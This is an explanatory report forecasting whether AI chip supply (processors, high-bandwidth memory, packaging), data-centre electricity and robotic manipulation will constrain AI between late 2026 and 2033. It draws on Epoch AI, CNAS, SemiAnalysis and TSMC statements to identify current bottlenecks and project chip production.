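# Forecasting whether chips, electricity and robotic manipulation will limit AI through 2033

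## What is being forecast, and what makes a constraint binding

Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, on specialised chips. The world's stock of those chips can draw more electricity than New York City. An AI system also needs a robot with working hands if it is to assemble, lift or repair things. All of this takes time to build, and in late 2026 the largest AI companies already want more chips than they can buy. The question is whether chips, electricity or robotic manipulation (grasping, moving and changing objects, as distinct from walking or navigating) will limit AI between late 2026 and about 2033.

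People give contradictory answers, partly because they mean different things by "hold back" and by "AI". Someone who calls electricity the bottleneck may mean that the next model will arrive late, that customers will wait longer for answers, or that productivity statistics will not change. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

### Compute and the chips that supply it

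Compute, short for computing power, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip. Developers use compute for training, which sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model when a person or another program uses it. They also use some for experiments.

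An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, explains how such a chip comes together:

- The processor does the arithmetic. Nearly all processors for AI come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).
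- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it, and it is the most expensive component.
- Advanced packaging is the step in which TSMC joins processor and memory into one finished unit.

A chip that lacks any of these is unusable, so output grows only as fast as the slowest of the three.

Chips also differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents, which compare chips with Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The number of H100-equivalents is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and divided by the H100's peak speed, with both speeds in 8-bit operations per second (8-bit refers to the precision of the numbers). Amazon's Trainium2 chip is about two-thirds as fast as the H100, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You,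 Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts 1.5 of them as one H100-equivalent. It puts 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two Amazon campuses, which is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

H100-equivalents are a convenient but somewhat crude unit, because they measure peak speed and ignore memory, which matters a lot for inference. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet Epoch AI groups the two together in its sales estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a newer index that includes memory and the links between chips shows capacity for agentic inference (serving AI agents that work through many steps) growing 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew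 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore be right about chips and still too low on how much AI work those chips can do.

Sales figures also overstate the number of chips in operation, because buyers need time to install what they have bought. A developer may rent much of its compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute developers use separately from the compute they own.

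### When a constraint binds

An input is a binding constraint when a little more of it would raise output, with everything else held fixed, and a little more of the other inputs would not. Usable compute gives a clean case, because a chip without electricity computes nothing. Let C be the number of chips delivered and P the number of chips that the available power can run. Then

usable compute = the smaller of C and P.

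Suppose manufacturers have delivered 10 million identical chips, but data centres have power for only 8 million, so 2 million wait in warehouses. Another million chips would raise the number in warehouses to 3 million, while a new power plant with enough electricity for a million chips would raise the number running to 9 million. The binding constraint is therefore electricity, not chip supply. The table extends the example, with all figures in millions of chips.

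| Chips delivered | Power available for | Chips running | Gain from 1 more chip | Gain from power for 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

At 10 and 10 neither input helps alone, and only an increase in both raises output. Past that point the chip supply binds.

An input's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would raise the value of output. Suppose each running chip earns its owner $10,000 a year (an invented figure), and there are 10 million chips but only enough power for 8 million. The shadow price of another chip is then zero, and the shadow price of the power to run one more chip is $10,000 a year. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours over a year, so the owner would gain by paying any price up to about $1.14 per kilowatt-hour, many times the normal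 industrial rate. Electricity bills don't reflect this value when the grid allocates connections by queue, because whoever reaches the front pays the ordinary rate. Shadow prices can stay well above market prices for as long as the queue lasts, and they explain why companies short of power will pay for generators that would otherwise make no economic sense.

Real supply chains differ from the example in ways that matter for a forecast. One is that more efficient chips can substitute for additional power. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, released in 2020. The owner of a data center full of A100s can therefore roughly triple its compute by replacing them with B200s, without using more power. So a new chip still has some value where power is short, if it is more efficient than the one it replaces.

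One constraint can also contain others. The C in the formula is the smallest of three numbers: processors made, sets of memory made, and packages that TSMC can assemble. Epoch AI judged HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production as of late 2025. But if finished chips were piling up for lack of electricity, making more memory would add to the pile without increasing usable compute.

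A ceiling also differs from a constraint that binds today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) calculates how many humanoid robots the world's current output of each component could support. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and a humanoid needs four, which gives the same limit. There are enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Because the two kinds of reducer tie, as in the fourth row of the table, doubling the supply of only one would not raise the ceiling.

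But manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The ceiling was about thirty times higher, though it is generous because it assigns every reducer in the world to robots. Extra reducers would have added almost nothing to output that year, because demand was low. Denain and Rivière note that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work, and that buyers want them mainly for research and marketing. Reducers would start to bind if robots became useful and orders ran into the hundreds of thousands. Claims that "X caps Y" are often conditional in this way, so a forecaster has to ask whether Y is likely to get close to the cap.

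A high shadow price also attracts investment, because suppliers of the scarce input can profit by expanding. The input that binds in one year may therefore be plentiful three years later, and a different input may bind instead.

### What a shortage can limit

A shortage can limit the best AI system that exists, how widely people use AI, or the effect of AI on the economy. Which of these it limits can depend on how managers allocate what they have. If a developer gets 20% less compute than it planned for, it can take the whole cut from inference, so the new model arrives on schedule but customers face higher prices and tighter usage limits. Or it can protect its paying customers by cutting training and experiments, which delays the next model.

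Economic effect can lag behind both. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from when an AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when AI actually does half of them. The gap includes the time taken by release, regulation, and adapting the system to particular jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten, and compares it to the spread of the personal computer, which took about twenty years. If these estimates, which are only one person's, are roughly right, a system that reached the 90% mark in 2030 could easily have most of its effect on employment after 2033, even if chips and electricity were abundant. In that case, it would be a mistake to attribute the weak economic effect before then to a shortage of compute.

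The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on this kind of slide between the time scales of research and deployment. Surveys have begun to ask these questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a monthly panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting. The panel covers robotics and economic effects in separate rounds. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) likewise treat economic effects as a separate subject in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

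The distinction is sharper for robots than for chatbots. One robot in a laboratory can show that a capability exists, but changing how people build houses or staff warehouses takes very large numbers of robots, all of which have to be manufactured.

### Whether general AI needs hands

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of what people can do. AGI has no agreed definition, and the role of robots in a forecast depends almost entirely on which definition the forecaster picks.

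Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a much-cited question on when developers will announce the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* holds a copy of the wording from March 2026. A single unified software system has to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human, with text, images and audio;
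- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields of expertise;
- solve programming problems, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that mirrors the question in an older wording, puts at 90% accuracy on problems of job-interview difficulty.

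The model car test is a narrower hurdle than it first looks, because the system may use any suitable robotic hardware and needs to succeed only once. There is no requirement for price, speed, or repeated success. But the system must be "unified", so a chatbot that passes three tests would not qualify if an unrelated assembly machine passed the fourth. An AI that met every other criterion would still not count until it could control hands well enough to put small parts together.

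The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical occupations such as plumbing and nursing. It requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

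These two definitions are exposed to different shortages. Poor manipulation can delay Metaculus's general AI indefinitely and has no direct bearing on the Institute's. With scarce compute it is nearly the reverse. If chips are short and inference is expensive, a system could exist in a laboratory, do every office job superbly, and still miss the Institute's cost limit or never go on sale. Metaculus sets no such limit, so only the compute needed to build and demonstrate the system matters. (A shortage severe enough to hold up training would delay both.)

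Metaculus lists a median of November 2030 for its question, whose definition includes a robot, while the Institute's expert median, conditional on AGI before 2100, was 2050. Requiring a robot would normally make the date later, so the model car evidently doesn't explain the difference. The two groups consist of different people, and "every occupation" is a very demanding phrase.

Some other definitions make clear whether robots are required, while others are ambiguous. FutureSearch's comparison of forecasts by individual researchers uses the automation of "most purely cognitive labor", which doesn't require robots. OpenAI's definition, as quoted in Ajeya Cotra's post asking for clearer milestones, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It is unclear whether that includes physical work such as bricklaying, and therefore how poor robotic manipulation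 would affect the forecast date.

### Why 2033 is a hard distance

Physical supply is hard to forecast seven years ahead. A new chip fabrication plant or large power plant commonly takes several years to go from decision to full output, so for the first two or three years a forecaster can mostly count what is already under construction. By 2033, however, equipment that nobody has yet ordered could be running. How much of it there is will depend on what investors believe about AI in 2028 or 2029, which will depend on how good AI is by then. Since AI's progress depends in turn on physical supply, forecasts of supply and capability each depend on the other.

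Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Seven more years at that pace would multiply the computing power sold per quarter by roughly 650. Because growth compounds, a doubling time of twelve months would multiply it by only 128, about a fifth as much. Three years of data are not enough to determine which doubling time will hold in 2031.

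Long lead times also cause manufacturers to build too much capacity or too little. Capacity ordered during a shortage arrives years later, possibly during a glut, and manufacturers who fear that glut order less capacity than their customers ask for.

Robots add a further delay because factories must be built before a fleet can accumulate. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. In their scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027 and building capacity takes up much of 2028. A breakthrough in manipulation in 2032 could therefore change what the best AI system can do by 2033, but it would come too late to put many robots to work by then.

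## Finding which input is short now

A forecast to 2033 has to start from whichever input is short today. That input is hard to identify because nobody can look up a shadow price, and an input can be very expensive without limiting AI.

### Tests from development economics

Economists who study poor countries have a similar problem. A country may lack savings, schools, roads and reliable courts at once, and its government can't fix everything. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argued that the government should look for the shortage that, if eased, would raise growth the most. The economists expected a binding shortage to show in the price people will pay for the scarce thing.

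Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little in the 1990s, but a lack of savings was a binding constraint on growth only in Brazil. Brazil had a real overnight interest rate of more than 30% in 1998 and had borrowed about as much abroad as lenders would allow. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and investment barely moved.

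Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, developed this approach into a working method. MCC (the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency) credits them with four tests. Three of those, plus a check on factory utilisation, give a procedure that works for AI:

1. Compare the input's price with its own history. A high price may only mean that the input is costly to make, while a price that climbs when it would normally fall is better evidence of a shortage.
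2. Check whether suppliers are running at full capacity. This matters most where they ration by contract or queue, because the price then understates the shortage.
3. Look for buyers who pay to get round the shortage, for example by financing a supplier's factory or keeping old equipment running.
4. See whether output rises when the supply of the input does. This is the most direct test, but the answer often comes too late to help.

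The remaining MCC test is whether businesses that rely heavily on the input are struggling while those that need little of it prosper.

An input can be expensive without limiting production. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The widest error ranges for these estimates are 42–62% and 54–73%. Memory was short by late 2025, but its rising share of the cost doesn't prove that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288, so the share could have risen without a shortage.

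### Packaging first, then memory

Advanced packaging was already limiting AI chip production in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, before memory became the tighter limit.

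The evidence for this switch is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of each component's world supply that went to the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer sold and adjusts for unsold and unfinished ones. It then shifts the total back by eight to ten weeks, because factories use components before the finished chips are sold. It multiplies the result by the amount of each component in a chip, allowing for parts that fail, to get consumption, then divides that by total supply to get the share.

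TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, assembles several chips at a time on a wafer, a disc of silicon. Industry analysts put its capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025. Averaging the midpoints gives 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 of them, which is 58% of the total.

For all four designers together, the shares in selected quarters were:

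| Component | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

Packaging passes the fourth test fairly well. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, Nvidia's use of that capacity doubled, from 187,000 wafers in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025. The four designers had been using nearly all of TSMC's capacity, but then they no longer did, and memory became scarcer than packaging.

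Memory tightened because new chips needed far more of it and because US export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which took effect in December 2024, sharply cut sales to China and left more for American designers. Chinese companies were stockpiling in late 2024, so the 36% of memory that the four designers didn't take was not spare. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped Chinese companies about 7 million stacks in December alone.

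Epoch AI runs 10,000 simulations over its uncertain inputs to get 90% intervals, and it trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. The highest figure in each row of the table is among the least certain. The packaging figure for early 2025 depends heavily on the assumed timing, and the memory figure for late 2025 depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory belongs in that quarter.

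Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of packaging and 90% of memory in 2025 as a whole. An Epoch AI estimate from March 2026 had both above 90%. If the consumption estimate is right, uncertainty about TSMC's capacity alone could put the packaging share anywhere between about 81% and 94%. But the memory share rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, which is too large a change for errors of this size to explain. The market research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of 2025 memory at 68%, close to Epoch AI's 69%.

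Leading-edge wafers, which carry the processors themselves, were less of a constraint. The four designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. (Other Epoch AI estimates give 11% or 12%.) Phone and computer makers used far more, so AI companies could outbid them for extra wafers even when the factories were busy.

That cushion is shrinking because new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which only 1.4 million were 3-nanometre. If all the wafers the four designers used that year had been 3-nanometre, they would have taken about 27% of the 3-nanometre supply.

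### Where electricity fits in

All of this concerns how many chips factories could make. According to CNAS, the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025 was power for their data centers. Epoch AI says packaging and then memory ran short in those same years.

Epoch AI's component data leave out data-center power, so they can't show whether chips or power was scarcer. If power had been the limit everywhere, buyers probably wouldn't have kept taking up nearly all the available memory for chips they couldn't switch on. But chips waiting for power would be sitting with their buyers, so they wouldn't appear in a chipmaker's inventory figures. Most likely, chips limited some companies and power limited others.

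### Prices and factories in 2026

CNAS argues that in 2026 the tightest constraint shifted to chip production. The tests mostly support this.

Renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, which is unusual for an ageing chip. CNAS cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which would normally cut a given chip's rent by more than half in three years. Rent for the newer B200 also rose, from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to more than $5.04 in mid-March, according to an index by the data firm Silicon Data.

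These rents show that usable compute is scarce, but not whether a chip shortage is the cause. The customer is renting a chip that somebody has already installed, powered and cooled, so a shortage of electricity would also push up the rent.

Memory prices are more informative, since a power shortage would tend to reduce orders for memory. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600% in 2025, and flash storage rose by more than 300%. Makers build high-bandwidth memory from DRAM, and it needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each shift towards AI greatly reduces the ordinary supply. Makers had also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money.

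Utilisation matters more than price for wafers, because TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. It reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even if they pay less. Its 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

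Buyers are also trying to get around the shortage. Epoch AI notes that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Meta plans to keep some older servers running longer because it can't buy new ones fast enough. Analysts expect the memory shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

The fourth test can't be applied yet because new chip factories take years to build. Memory and leading-edge wafers pass the other three, which is strong evidence that they were limiting the industry as a whole in the first half of 2026. The evidence is stronger for memory because its price also jumped.

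### Why companies name different shortages

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". A few months earlier, Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, his chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory.

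These statements are compatible because what a company lacks depends on what it has already signed for. A company that secured power early runs out of chips, and vice versa. SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing" by March 2026, yet packaging limits reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

Which input is short also depends on the country. Chinese companies are short of chips because export controls keep most of the best ones out and domestic production is small. CEPA, a policy institute, cites an estimate by US official Jeffrey Kessler that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a fraction of Chinese demand. Kessler oversees the export controls, so he had some reason to choose a low number. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its top chip in 2026.

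American companies can partly avoid a power shortage at home by building data centers abroad. CNAS points out that executives who call chips the tightest constraint are already counting on those foreign data centers. If the US government blocked chip exports to allied countries, powered data centers could become the limit again without any change in chip production.

The two constraints also affect each other. Chips pile up in warehouses, as in the earlier example, only if the power shortage is a surprise, because a company that expects one orders no more chips than it can run. An absence of idle chips is therefore poor evidence that power is plentiful. Smaller orders also lead chipmakers to build less capacity, so a power shortage in one year can help cause a chip shortage several years later, when more power is available.

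### What the speakers have to gain

Nearly everyone who talks publicly about the shortage has a stake in it. Chip and memory makers benefit if customers believe supply will stay tight, because those customers order early and accept higher prices. AI companies benefit from saying they can't get enough compute, because it is a flattering explanation for usage limits and can help them raise money.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for instance, said in February 2026 that if Anthropic and OpenAI had twice the compute, their revenues would quadruple. He sells the chips and offered no calculation, so his claim deserves little weight. Wei's claim is harder to dismiss. He also benefits if people believe wafers are scarce, but he has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, which doesn't help him sell wafers.

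CNAS lists sixteen statements by executives between October 2025 and April 2026. In seven of them, including those from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the speaker complains of too little compute, capacity or supply without saying which input is missing. All seven would be just as true if the missing input were electricity. CNAS also has a policy position, since it uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. That argument is much stronger if chips are the limit, because American companies lose little when a chip is exported if they have no power to run it.

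Actions that could hurt a company's business are better evidence than any of these statements. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours in March 2026, at the risk of annoying paying customers, which shows that it was short of compute, though again not why. Meta's decision to keep old servers points more specifically to memory, because the company was responding to a memory shortage and old servers don't save electricity.

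### Whether the shortage has moved since the spring

Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the latest statement in the CNAS list is from April 2026, so the case that chips are still the tightest input in October 2026 rests mainly on how slowly supply can respond. CNAS expected tightness through at least the end of 2026, and Wei said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Epoch AI reports that the memory shortage should last through 2027. These are forecasts, two of them made in May, and a sudden fall in demand or delays at many data centers could already have made them wrong.

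The next company results should help show whether that has happened. If memory prices and TSMC's utilisation both fall while rents for running chips stay high, power or data-center space has probably become the tighter input. If rents fall too, weaker demand is the more likely explanation. If agents keep shifting work to ordinary processors (CPUs), for example by browsing the web, CPUs could be the next input to run short, and none of Epoch AI's three component series would pick that up.

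## Projecting chip production to 2033

The computing power sold has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. Some of that growth came from new factories, some from faster chips, and some from factory output that used to go into phones. The output that can be diverted from phones will run out first, so a projection has to treat these sources separately.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

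Making a processor starts with an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus onto a wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. An analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, but did not say how many machines. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said on the same call that he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion. By October he was describing equipment supply as tight, according to the Chinese-language transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

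The machine then needs a clean room, a factory hall with almost no dust in the air. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) say that TSMC and the memory makers can't add lines quickly because they are short of clean-room space. A new fab (chip factory) usually takes two to three years to build, though it can go a little faster. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. Developing a new manufacturing process and bringing it to high volume takes five to seven years.

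A fab costs tens of billions of dollars. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said this would probably pay for four or more fabs, so each would cost up to about $25 billion. Fabs in Taiwan are cheaper.

Memory makers also have to build clean rooms first, so two to three years is a reasonable guess for new memory lines. They can convert existing lines to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sooner, but then they make less ordinary memory.

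Packaging is the easiest step to expand, because TSMC isn't the only company that can do it. Nvidia has used Amkor, and Google and Amazon are adopting an Intel packaging method for some chips. TSMC is putting 10–20% of its 2026 capital budget ($6–13 billion) into packaging, testing, masks and smaller items, and 70–80% ($42–51 billion) into advanced manufacturing processes.

Even so, packaging is in short supply again. In March, SemiAnalysis thought the shortage was easing, but in July Wei called packaging "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". This is partly because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of 3-nanometre wafers it expects to make, since packaging lines would stand idle without processors to package.

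### Why high-bandwidth memory uses so much of a wafer

HBM already needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, which arrives in 2026, and to rise further in 2027.

Each layer of an HBM stack loses area to the vertical wires that carry data through the stack, and to a much wider connection with the processor. Stacking also wastes good silicon, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 99% of layers worked (an invented figure), 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of twelve-layer stacks. The industry is now moving from eight layers to twelve. Nvidia also wants memory that runs at about 11 gigabits per second per pin, and makers have trouble producing enough stacks that reach that speed.

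The amount of memory in each AI chip is rising. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. A fixed supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would therefore equip only about a quarter as many Rubin Ultras as Rubins.

Weak phone and PC sales will free less production capacity for HBM than a comparison in bits suggests. SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only 20–27% of that demand. SemiAnalysis expects shipments to fall by just 10–15%, and thinks memory makers have already planned for that.

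Memory makers also have less reason now to convert production lines to HBM. HBM was once clearly more profitable, but ordinary memory has become so expensive that its margins match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. Customers will probably have to pay more for HBM from 2027 to get makers to switch.

### Why suppliers fear building too much

Most of a fab's cost is fixed, so a fab that opens during a glut can lose money for years. Memory makers cut back in 2023 because of such losses. TSMC was cautious too. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

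In July Wei explained why he discounts what customers tell him: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If two cloud companies each sincerely expect to win 60% of a market, together they will order chips for 120% of it. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and sends staff to check whether American data centers are being built and have power.

TSMC also loses relatively little by adding capacity cautiously, and less than it would lose by building a fab it couldn't fill. Wei says it takes a customer about five years to move to another manufacturer, so buyers who can't get enough wafers mostly wait.

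TSMC has become much bolder about investing in 2026, though. In July it raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October it kept that budget and raised its sales growth forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. The average forecast for its capital spending in 2027 is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once, up from the four or five that used to be normal, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

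Memory makers can afford to expand. Samsung expects its third-quarter operating profit to be almost nine times the year-earlier figure, and Wei mentioned one memory company's 86% gross margin. SemiAnalysis says total memory capacity is growing and HBM takes most of the increase. But there is no list of memory fabs with dates like TSMC's, so memory is the weakest part of any forecast of chip supply.

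Expansion could still stop abruptly. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the brokerage eToro, warns that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because financing became expensive or because AI companies chose to develop models more slowly. Wei expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, but says he isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

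### The end of outbidding phone makers

Nearly all the main AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. Chiam and colleagues model how many 3-nanometre wafers each product needs, including the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. They project that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Raising AI's share of these wafers from 60% to 86% increases its supply by 43% without any new fabs. Going from 86% to 100% would add only 16%, and any further growth would require producing more wafers.

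Phone makers are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, and AI chips will follow, so AI companies can again outbid phone makers for capacity. This won't add much either. Phones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68%. If AI companies took over every phone order, high-performance computing would get a one-time increase of about 31%.

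SemiAnalysis also calculated how many AI chips could be made from wafers meant for phones. Phone makers were due to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Using 5% of them for AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPU v7s (Google's own AI chip). Using 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging. The world bought roughly 10 million AI chips in 2025, so even the 25% shift would be a modest addition.

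After about 2027, AI will need new fabs or better chips to keep growing. New 3-nanometre fabs are due to start production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and again in Tainan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it expects its annual 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

### More chips or faster chips

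Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 times a year dates from October 2026. Its earlier estimate, from January, was 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two differ mainly because the January trend started in 2022 and so included 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 arrived.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

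Epoch AI's January table makes it possible to separate the number of chips from their speed:

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2 times |
| Computing power sold, in H100-equivalents | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9 times |
| Average chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4 times |

So speed per chip accounted for most of the growth. In that year Nvidia's customers switched from the H100 to Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast, and Google went from a chip a fifth as fast as an H100 to one nearly as fast as an H100.

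Google's figures for the following year look similar. It received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 a year later, with a combined 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips barely changed, but their computing power rose about 2.5 times. (The two counts come from different editions of the data, so the match is approximate.)

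Speed per chip probably can't keep rising this fast. Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Part of that growth came from replacing 32-bit arithmetic with less precise 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, and there is little room to go lower. Newer chips also often contain more silicon, so each one uses more of a wafer. If growth in speed per chip returns to a factor of 1.6 a year, manufacturers will have to make 56% more chips every year to keep total computing power growing by a factor of 2.5.

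### Working the projection

Epoch AI's January table adds up to about 18 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but it covers only part of the last quarter. If sales that quarter matched those of the quarter before, the total was about 20 million, of which 13.5 million were sold during 2025. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty about growth.

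If the total grows g times a year for the eight years to the end of 2033, then

total in 2033 = 20 million × g⁸.

With g at 1.5, 2 or 2.5, this gives about 0.5, 5 or 30 billion H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's growth factor of 2.5, however, applies to annual sales, not the running total. If annual sales grow at the same three rates from 13.5 million, the totals are about 1, 7 and 34 billion. The low case is double what it was when the rate was applied to the running total, because about two-thirds of all chips sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. Even flat sales would therefore raise the total by about two-thirds in 2026.

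Converting sales into wafers helps show which case is plausible. The four big American designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025, a tenth of the world's 3.8 million. The number they need in 2033 depends on how quickly computing power per wafer grows. A low assumption is 1.3 times a year, roughly the rate at which computing power per dollar improves. A high assumption is 1.6 times a year, which would mean that chips kept getting faster at the usual rate without using more silicon.

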